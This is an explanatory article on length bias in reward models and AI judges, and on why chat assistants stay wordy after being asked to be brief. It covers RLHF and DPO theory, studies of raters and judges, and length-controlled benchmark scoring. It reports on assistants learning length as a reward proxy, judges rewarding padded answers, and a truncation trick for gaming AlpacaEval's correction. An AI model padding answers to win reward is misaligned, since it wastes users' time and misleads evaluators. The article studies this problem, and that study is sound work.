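# Length bias in reward models and why assistants stay wordy when asked to be brief

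## How assistants learn from preferences, and what counts as too long

Length bias is the tendency to score longer answers higher than shorter ones of equal quality. Researchers have found it in people paid to compare answers and in the language models that now often do this work instead. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn partly from such scores. They also tend to write at length, sometimes after the user has asked them to be brief, and length bias is a plausible explanation.

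In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked several assistants, "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, replied with the single word "Jupiter". Three models from 2025 gave the same answer but added correct information that the question did not call for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the diameter in miles and kilometers, and Gemini 3 Pro added a bulleted list of facts about the planet's size. DeepSeek-V3.2 added a longer list that included the Great Red Spot, and a closing sentence about Jupiter being the undisputed king of the planets.

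Now suppose the user asks again and adds "be brief". One word would still be enough. If the assistant replies with two sentences, keeping the diameter but dropping the Great Red Spot, it has shortened its answer but still written more than the user wanted. This could happen for several different reasons. To tell them apart, we need to know something about how developers make an assistant and be careful about what "too long" means.

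### The training sequence

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised September 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if filling out a list of questions.

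Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer prompts. People write good answers, and developers train the model to predict them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI with about 13,000 prompts to build InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, and their method became standard. The model also picks up the length of the example answers, so it has a habitual length before anyone compares its own answers.

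Developers next collect preference comparisons, which they can gather in bulk because saying which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. These raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The next stage uses only the winner of each pair, so a rater who picks a longer answer for its one extra correct fact leaves the same record as a rater who picks it because it looks thorough.

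Developers then train a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to take a prompt and a complete answer and output a single number. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the assistant in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The score applies to the whole answer, so a superfluous closing paragraph gets the same score as the good answer above it.

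Training has become more elaborate since 2022. Lambert describes leading developers running many rounds of training, some of which reward the model for solutions that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Some newer recipes train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. AI judges, which are language models used in place of human raters, supply many of the comparisons. Preference training is still used, mainly to shape style, including tone, format and length.

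### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Two formulas carry most of the theory. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, links a rater's choice to the rewards. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂),

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of winning. A gap of 1 in favor of y₁ gives it a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that y₁ wins. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

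The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the comparisons contain no direct judgment that an answer is too long. They can show only that it lost to a particular shorter one. If no rater compared the one-word answer "Jupiter" with the paragraph about Jupiter, the reward model has to extrapolate from other prompts.

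Reinforcement learning then seeks a policy with high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was fitted on, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The best possible policy under this trade-off has a simple form, which earlier work had already derived:

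π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting policy, π* is the trained policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the starting policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

The constant β controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model, so a smaller β lets the reward change the assistant more. In an invented example, the starting model gives a one-word answer nine times as often as a paragraph, and the reward model scores the paragraph higher by 0.5, a mild preference equivalent to raters choosing the paragraph about 62 percent of the time. At β = 1, the one-word answer remains over five times as likely as the paragraph. At β = 0.25, the two are nearly level. At β = 0.1, the paragraph is about sixteen times as likely as the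 single word. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, but that value is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. As Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models can therefore produce different assistants even if they rank every pair of answers identically. The formula also assumes perfect optimization, which an actual training run only approximates.

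Both formulas depend on the prompt x, which includes any request to be brief, so they allow an assistant to learn to give short answers when a user asks for them. A reward model that scored short answers higher when the prompt said "be brief" would push the assistant toward complying. Whether a real reward model does so depends on which comparisons raters made on such prompts and on how the model generalizes from other comparisons.

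Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons instead of using a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The reward is only implicit, and equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained assistant's probability of writing a given answer and the starting model's.

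Models trained this way could be wordy from the start. OpenAI's instructions to raters for the final evaluations of InstructGPT listed "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could hedge at length over simple questions. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that no one could accurately predict the outcome and discussed the ball's weight, the pumpkin's material and the distance between them before saying that the pumpkin might break. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They suspected that raters had therefore rewarded hedging, and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

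When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described the model as "often excessively verbose" and blamed its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also blamed over-optimization, which means pushing a score so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. The launch post gave no measurements for either cause. The pumpkin case suggests that raters can also lengthen answers indirectly, by rewarding another quality, in this case caution, that takes more words to express.

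### Length, verbosity and requests for brevity

Length is a count of characters, words or tokens. Verbosity is length that adds nothing for the reader, so a ten-page contract may have none, while a two-line reply that opens with "Great question!" has some. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize in training, because longer answers can be more informative, and distinguishes this from length that is only spuriously correlated with what raters liked. A preference for longer answers is length bias only if it persists when the longer answer is no better.

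Measuring verbosity, unlike length, requires a standard for how long a reply should be. Borisov and colleagues use the minimal sufficient answer, which is the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user, and they count anything beyond it as excess. The standard is "Jupiter" for the planet question and one short command for a request to count the lines in a file. The method works well when a question has a single brief answer that nearly everyone would agree on. It is much less useful for "Should I refinance my mortgage?", where people differ over how much is enough. Even on the planet question, a child writing a school report might want to know the diameter too.

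Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning can be many times longer than the reply. The visible answer is the part addressed to the user. For example, a model may reason for a thousand words and then answer "Jupiter". The reasoning takes computing time and may try the user's patience, but the user has only one word to read. Someone who types "be brief" normally means the visible answer, so "length" below refers to the length of the visible answer unless the text says otherwise.

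Default length is how long an assistant's answer is when the prompt doesn't specify a length. It poorly predicts how the assistant responds to instructions about length. An assistant that writes 200 words by default may drop to 10 when asked to be brief, while one that writes 60 may drop only to 50. The first would look worse in a test of default length but would better serve a user who asks for a short answer.

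A request for brevity can be a general phrase, a numeric limit or a required format. A phrase such as "be concise" leaves the length up to the assistant. A numeric limit such as "under 50 words" is easy to check, and so is a format such as "one line only", provided it is clear what the format applies to. A user who asks for a "Python one-liner" has limited the code to one line but hasn't said whether an explanation may accompany it. Raters for InstructGPT marked whether answers satisfied explicit limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", and Ouyang and colleagues report that the model met explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built on. So the same training that may lengthen answers by default can also make a model better at following stated limits.

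Residual verbosity is the length that remains beyond what a brevity request called for. If an assistant answers in 60 words by default, and in 35 when the user asks for at most 20, it has cut 25 words and left 15 of residual verbosity. If the user only says "be concise", somebody has to decide how much length the request allowed, and two reasonable people may decide differently. The extra words aren't necessarily useless. A warning that two medicines interact dangerously could be residual verbosity and still be the most valuable sentence in the reply.

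There are four possible explanations when an assistant stays wordy after being asked to be brief. It may have misread the request, taking "be brief" to allow two sentences when the user wanted one word. It may have understood the request but failed to carry it out, for instance because it cannot count its own words accurately; InstructGPT had trouble writing summaries in a set number of sentences. There may have been a reason for the extra words, as with the medicines. Or the assistant may have learned to use length as a reward proxy, a feature that went with reward in training and that it now produces whether or not it serves the user.

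Of the four explanations, only the trained tendency would make residual verbosity a product of length bias. A single wordy reply is consistent with any of them, or with several at once, so telling them apart requires changing one thing at a time. If replacing "be brief" with a numerical length limit removes the excess, the request was probably too vague. If answers shorten on request after developers retrain the assistant on a reward without the length bias, that points to the original reward as the cause.

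## Do raters and AI judges prefer length or information?

Preference data record only which answer won, so when the longer one wins, the rater or AI judge may have preferred its extra information or simply its length.

### Holding quality equal

A judge, whether a human rater or an AI, has a length bias if it tends to pick the longer of two equally good answers. Given many such pairs, the size of the bias is

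b = P(judge picks the longer answer) − P(judge picks the shorter answer).

Scores range from −1 for a judge that always picks the shorter answer to 1 for one that always picks the longer. An unbiased judge scores 0, whether it calls every pair a tie or picks at random. Quality depends on the prompt, so adding Jupiter's diameter to a reply might improve it for a curious user and make it worse for one who wrote "be brief".

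It is hard to find answers that differ in length but are equal in quality, because longer answers often contain more information. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time. The longer answer might really be better in 60 percent of pairs, with raters always spotting the better one. Or length might be unrelated to quality, with raters leaning toward longer answers. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. They note that a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one in preference data. Length is an especially difficult case because it partly indicates quality.

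### A slight lean toward longer answers

Human raters usually choose the longer answer only somewhat more often than the shorter one. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that raters preferred the longer answer in 59.78 percent of the pairs in an evaluation set drawn from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. A program that always picked the longer answer would therefore agree with the raters almost 60 percent of the time, about as often as the reward models that Cai and colleagues trained did on the same pairs.

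Other datasets show a weaker preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzed human preference data in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2 percent. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that people and AI judges both slightly favored the longer answer, people a little more so. This preference weakened when the answers differed by more than 100 words, possibly because the longest answers contained gibberish.

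Even a small preference for long answers in the comparisons can have a large effect after training. Suppose answers come in only two lengths and a reward model can tell them apart only by length. If the long answer wins 59.78 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when long answers score ln(0.5978/0.4022), or about 0.40, more than short ones. With β = 0.1, the formula for the trained policy then multiplies the odds of a long answer by about fifty. A split of 51 to 49 gives a reward gap of only 0.04, but at β = 0.02 that still multiplies the odds by about seven. In 100,000 comparisons, such a split is more than six standard errors from an even one, so it would be distinguishable from noise. Real reward models can use other features and real training stops short of the optimum, so these multipliers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect.

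The most detailed evidence on people comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They reanalyzed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four chatbots on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each one, where it appeared on the screen, and eleven other features of the text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher. This was the strongest association they found, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt. Between answers from the same model, the length effect fell to 1.84 points but was still larger than the effect of relevance.

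Answers in PRISM were short, with a median of 57 words. Going from 57 words to 90 may well add something useful, so the result is little evidence of whether people would prefer 600 words to 300. Chen and colleagues also excluded answers of fewer than three words, most of which came from a single model, so a one-word answer such as "Jupiter" would not have counted. The length effect was stronger for longer prompts and for controversial topics, where there is more to say.

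### Early tests of AI judges

Much of the worry about AI judges comes from tests on models that developers have long since replaced. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first asked GPT-4 to compare answers that one small model had written to the same creative prompt, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 favored the longer answers, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large. But Saito and colleagues acknowledge that the longer answers may have been better.

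They therefore used a public dataset of human choices between conversations. They measured how often the AI judge disagreed with the human when the human had chosen the shorter answer, and subtracted the rate of disagreement when the human had chosen the longer one. The difference was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5, so both models were much worse at predicting human choices when the person had preferred the shorter answer than when they had preferred the longer one.

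This measure compares the AI judge with human choices, not with answer quality, so a judge that copied a biased rater perfectly would score zero. The score can also be positive when the judge favors longer answers no more than people do. Suppose both pick the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs but disagree on 30. Because their totals match, the human must have chosen the shorter answer in 15 of those disagreements and the longer in the other 15. The judge is then wrong on 15 of the 40 pairs where the human chose the shorter answer and 15 of the 60 where the human chose the longer, which gives a measured bias of 0.125 (0.375 − 0.25). How much of GPT-4's 0.328 arose this way depends on how strongly the raters in the dataset favored longer answers.

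In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They replaced the final question in school mathematics problems with one asking for a number the problem already stated. For example, one problem says that a large pizza has 16 slices and then asks how many slices a large pizza has. They collected long ChatGPT answers with needless calculations, about 100 right and 100 wrong, and paired each with a short correct answer of the form "The answer is 16".

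When both answers were right, GPT-4 and ChatGPT preferred the long one. When the long answer was wrong, GPT-4 chose the short correct answer in 61 percent of cases and the long wrong one in 34 percent, while ChatGPT consistently chose the long wrong one. Chiang and Lee had built the set only from questions that GPT-4 answered correctly, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain its errors. The judges often criticized the short answer for giving no further details.

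Newer models do better on this kind of test. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four recent reward models picked a short correct solution over a wordier wrong one 75 to 85 percent of the time.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

A judge that can identify a wrong answer may still favor padding when nothing else separates two answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested this with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but written to add no new facts. The right verdict was a tie, so Soumik could calculate b as defined above. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama's score amounts to a net 22 verdicts for the longer answer. Claude's amounts to only a net six for the shorter answer and GPT-4o's to a net two, so it is safer to conclude only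 that neither showed a bias toward length.

Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88 percent of the time. The three that favored padding could therefore also identify the more complete answer, so a developer who tested them only on pairs where the longer answer was better would have missed their bias toward padding.

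Another 2026 study, *Reliability without Validity*, seems to show the opposite. Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 AI judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench, a standard set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and its verdicts. The largest was 0.0103, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

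In both studies, the judges included Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini 2.5 models. These models strongly preferred the longer answers in Soumik's padded pairs but showed correlations of 0.0025 or less on MT-Bench, so the tests must measure different things. The padded pairs differ in little but length, whereas the MT-Bench answers also differ in quality. A judge that prefers longer answers can show no correlation there if those answers are often worse. The correlations are also oddly small, since with 2,391 pairs even a judge that ignored length entirely would typically show a correlation about 0.02 from zero by chance. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions. For these reasons, their result is weak evidence that the newest judges are free of length bias, though it does suggest that length rarely decides their verdicts on ordinary pairs.

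*AudioJudge* (2025) helps reconcile the two findings. When people had rated two spoken answers as tied, every judge model it tested significantly preferred the longer one. But ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias barely changed how the judges ranked the competing systems. Such a bias may do little harm to a leaderboard, but it could matter more in training, because a policy's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality.

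### The case for information

Perhaps judges who prefer longer answers are usually right to. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge perceives in answer z to prompt x into two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x).

D, or desirability, covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and does not depend on length. H, or information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is high when a text is hard to predict from the prompt. Longer answers tend to have more information mass, and on this view that is the main reason they win comparisons.

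In one set of experiments, GPT-4 wrote answers and judged them against its own normal answers. Asking for detail raised the win rate above 50 percent, asking for concision lowered it, and asking for a detailed, relevant and logical answer raised it to about 70 percent. An answer pasted three times, which added no information, lost to the original, and answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details lost heavily. A judge that simply preferred length would have favored both the repeated and the padded answers.

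People also have reasons to like longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which aims to remove the influence of length from a reward model, acknowledges that true human preference may depend on length, since raters often favor thorough explanations with evidence and users sometimes ask for more detail. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24 percent of participants and requests for shorter ones from only 7 percent. Their method missed most requests of both kinds, but the results don't support the idea that people found 57-word answers too long.

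The theory is hard to test because Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge accepts the answer, which is close to the preference they want to explain. When a longer answer doesn't win, they can always say that its desirability fell, as they do for the pasted copies, which they call inconsistent. Entropy also measures unpredictability rather than usefulness, so adding the names of Jupiter's moons raises it whether or not the reader wants them.

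Three kinds of answer put more strain on the theory.

An answer padded with restatement should not beat the shorter original, and GPT-4's rejection of the pasted copies fits this. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test with a similar result, in which researchers lengthened lists by repeating items. The repetition fooled GPT-4 less than 10 percent of the time, but it fooled GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model more than 90 percent of the time. Soumik's padding was subtler because it elaborated on the answer instead of repeating it word for word, and three of the five judges still liked it. Some elaboration makes a point easier to follow, so preferring it isn't always a mistake. But information mass, in any useful sense, can't explain an advantage for text written to contain no new facts.

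It is hard to find answers that differ in length but not in content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to make answers wordier without changing their other qualities. Reward models and AI judges preferred the wordy version 60.1 percent of the time, which corresponds to a b of about 0.2 if there were no ties. The AI judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. But in the paper's example, the wordy answer also contains more information. The short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress, while the wordy one adds jogging, the stress hormone cortisol and a duration of thirty minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. *AudioJudge*'s tied pairs are a cleaner test because people had already called the answers equal, and the judges still favored the longer ones.

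A judge can respond entirely to information and still reward an answer that serves the user badly. The case closest to everyday use is a correct answer with true but unwanted facts, which Chiang and Lee's pairs of two correct answers approximate. The judges praised the long answers for showing more information, as Hu and colleagues' theory would predict, but Chiang and Lee had trouble finding the number the question asked for when they read the same answers. Hu and colleagues report a similar disagreement. Asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote several hundred words about the tweet's content, context and potential for harm. GPT-4 preferred this to a concise answer, but the human voters didn't.

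PRISM offers a rough check on whether human raters respond to information or to its appearance. After each conversation, participants said how factual and informative they had found the answer they liked best. Chen and colleagues found that longer answers seemed more factual and informative, with a standardized association of 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the density of numbers and names in the text. Both associations are small, and counting numbers and capital letters is a crude way to detect facts. Still, raters who can't check an answer may be using its length as a clue to how much its author knew.

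### Comparing two answers and reading one

A rater who compares answers side by side sees what each of them lacks. The answer "Jupiter" looks incomplete next to one that also gives the planet's diameter, but a user who sees only "Jupiter" is unlikely to miss the diameter. The rater also has to read both answers whichever wins, so choosing the shorter one doesn't save them any reading, as it would for the user. And a rater often judges somebody else's question without knowing what that person already knows, so they may reasonably pick the fuller answer to be safe, even though the user doesn't need that precaution.

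PRISM only partially supports this argument, because its raters wrote the prompts themselves and still favored length. Their ratings also tended to match their wishes, as participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But PRISM's raters, too, were comparing up to four answers at once, and most of their conversations were about values or controversial topics, where few people want a one-word reply.

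People reading one answer at a time behave less consistently. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health chatbots, participants tended to scan the longest answers for relevant parts, whereas in an earlier round with other chatbots they had more often read the whole answer. They didn't always notice the chatbots' questions. When the researchers brought up length, participants mostly said they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers, so people can sincerely approve of a long answer while leaving much of it unread. Skimming is harder with speech. In *LLM-Mediated Domain-Specific Voice Agents* (2024), two users of a voice assistant for textiles complained about long-winded replies, although another found a different version too brief.

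On simple questions the evidence favors short answers, but it is thin and mostly indirect. Borisov and colleagues rely on two earlier studies. Juneja and colleagues (2024) found that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and want complex ones only when the event requires them. Chou and Hsu (2021) linked lower mental effort in using a chatbot to more favorable attitudes and a stronger intention to keep using it. Neither finding directly shows that someone who asks for the largest planet would rather not hear its diameter. A direct test would have one group compare a short answer with a longer one that adds only true facts nobody asked for, and give each person in a second group just one of the two answers to use. If the first group preferred the longer answer and the second was happier with the shorter, training on preference data would be teaching assistants to satisfy raters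 even when that serves users worse.

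## Comparing answers as if they were equally long

Evaluators rank assistants using the same kind of comparison that developers use to train them, so a model can rank higher by writing longer answers. Since 2024, researchers have tried to correct for this with a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a judge would prefer one model's answers to another's if the two were the same length.

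### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 fixed prompts. The model under test and a baseline model answer each prompt, and an AI judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo served as both baseline and judge. The benchmark's designers had not corrected for length, because people showed a similar preference for longer answers in the data the designers analyzed. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could benefit far more from the judge's preference than they could have from people's.

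Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, using the same function σ as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(m beats b on prompt x) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x].

The first term is the general strength of model m relative to baseline b. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. Because tanh is steep near zero and levels off at 1, 200 extra characters matter more between answers of similar length than when one is already much longer. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt, since the baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks.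 Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties γ_x from all the models on the leaderboard, then fitted the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability of winning on each prompt and averages these probabilities. The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50 percent against itself, and if it scores 40 percent against the baseline, the baseline scores 60 percent against it.

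Suppose a model has a strength term of −0.4, making it somewhat weaker than the baseline, and a φ of 1.5. The difficulty term is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest. Within each half, the model's answer is as long as the baseline's on half the prompts and 1,000 characters longer on the others. The standard deviation of the length difference is 500 characters, so the length term for the longer answers is 1.5 × tanh(1,000 / 500), or about 1.45.

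| Difficulty term | Extra length | Win rate with length term | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1,000 characters | 82% | 52% |
| −0.5 | 1,000 characters | 63% | 29% |
| +0.5 | none | 52% | 52% |
| −0.5 | none | 29% | 29% |
| **Average** | | **57%** | **41%** |

The model wins 57 percent of the raw comparisons but only 41 percent after the correction for length. In this simplified example, 41 percent is its win rate on the prompts where the two answers were equally long. Real answers are rarely exactly the same length, so the regression has to estimate what the win rate would be if they were.

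Length control works poorly for a model whose answers are always much longer than the baseline's, because the verdicts would look the same whether the model was strong or merely wordy. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, but AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. One model in that study wrote 1,883 characters more on average than the model it was trained from, which made its length-controlled score doubtful. The paper suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing lengths.

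### Testing the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested their length correction by asking models either to be as concise as possible while giving the necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. Against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a raw win rate of 22.9 percent when concise and 64.3 percent when verbose. After the correction, the rates were 41.9 and 51.6 percent. For Mixtral, an open model, the raw scores ran from 13.7 to 24.6 percent and the corrected scores from 23.0 to 23.7. Even after the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers scored lower than its ordinary ones, perhaps because they left out something useful or because the correction was incomplete.

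They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain it. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, gained 20 places on AlpacaEval, while an open model that averaged 2,616 characters lost eight.

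The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could keep the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The model would then lose only when its answers were short, and the regression would attribute those losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the score rose from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. They therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the inflated score to 12.2 percent and barely changed the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

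AlpacaEval's baseline is now an old model, but evaluators still use its method of correcting for length. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applied the same kind of regression and found that the corrected and raw win rates agreed within one or two points, as expected for translation, where the source text largely determines how long the answer should be. Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with an AI judge, can include relative length as a factor when it estimates each model's strength. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this benchmark and reported both standard and length-controlled scores.

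### Style control on human votes

Chatbot Arena began as a project of the research group LMSYS and now belongs to a company called Arena. Its ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model that gives each assistant a single strength, β. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of style to the model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The features z compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. LMSYS then rescales the result. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference in length gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The fitted ratings β are the style-controlled ratings.

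The Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate φ for each. The Arena can therefore use votes on other models to correct the rating of a model that always writes long answers. This correction assumes that length sways voters equally for every model.

The length coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56 percent of the time. When length was the only control, its coefficient was 0.267. The table shows the ranks of some models before and after each kind of control.

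| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Although length had by far the largest coefficient, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus moved further in the rankings when LMSYS controlled only for formatting. The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long; the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111 when length is left out. A model's change in rank also depends on how much its answers differ in length and formatting from those of models ranked near it.

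The pattern was even clearer on a later leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20 percent. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that a factor missing from its statistical model could explain this and the other style effects.

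Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it made the version without style control the default for search in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added two more corrections to several leaderboards, one for a preference for the answer on the left and one for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Anyone can repeat the basic calculation with *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code Arena released under its former name, LMArena.

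The ranking depends on which features the evaluator counts as style. When Arena's *Sentiment Control* also adjusted for emoji and emotional tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

### Matching answers by length

An evaluator can also compare answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues, who attribute the advantage of longer answers mainly to the information in them, built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that does this. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same band.

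They tried this on the concise and detailed answers from their prompting experiments with GPT-4. The table shows how often people and GPT-4 preferred those answers, along with the length-controlled score.

| Prompt for | People, ordinary AlpacaEval | Length-controlled score | People, AdapAlpaca | GPT-4, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
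| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that the length-controlled score is badly out of line with human judgment, because it differs from the votes in the first column by 24, 7 and 17 points. But those voters were comparing answers of different lengths, and the score is meant to estimate the result if the lengths were equal. Votes on the matched pairs are a fairer standard, and the score differs from those by about 6, 2 and 10 points. The 10-point gap is still worrying, because people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers at matched length, yet those answers scored slightly below GPT-4's ordinary ones after length control. The regression may have removed some real quality along with the length. But the matched references may also have been weaker than GPT-4's normal answers, since Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching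 or cutting an answer to fit a length band can damage it.

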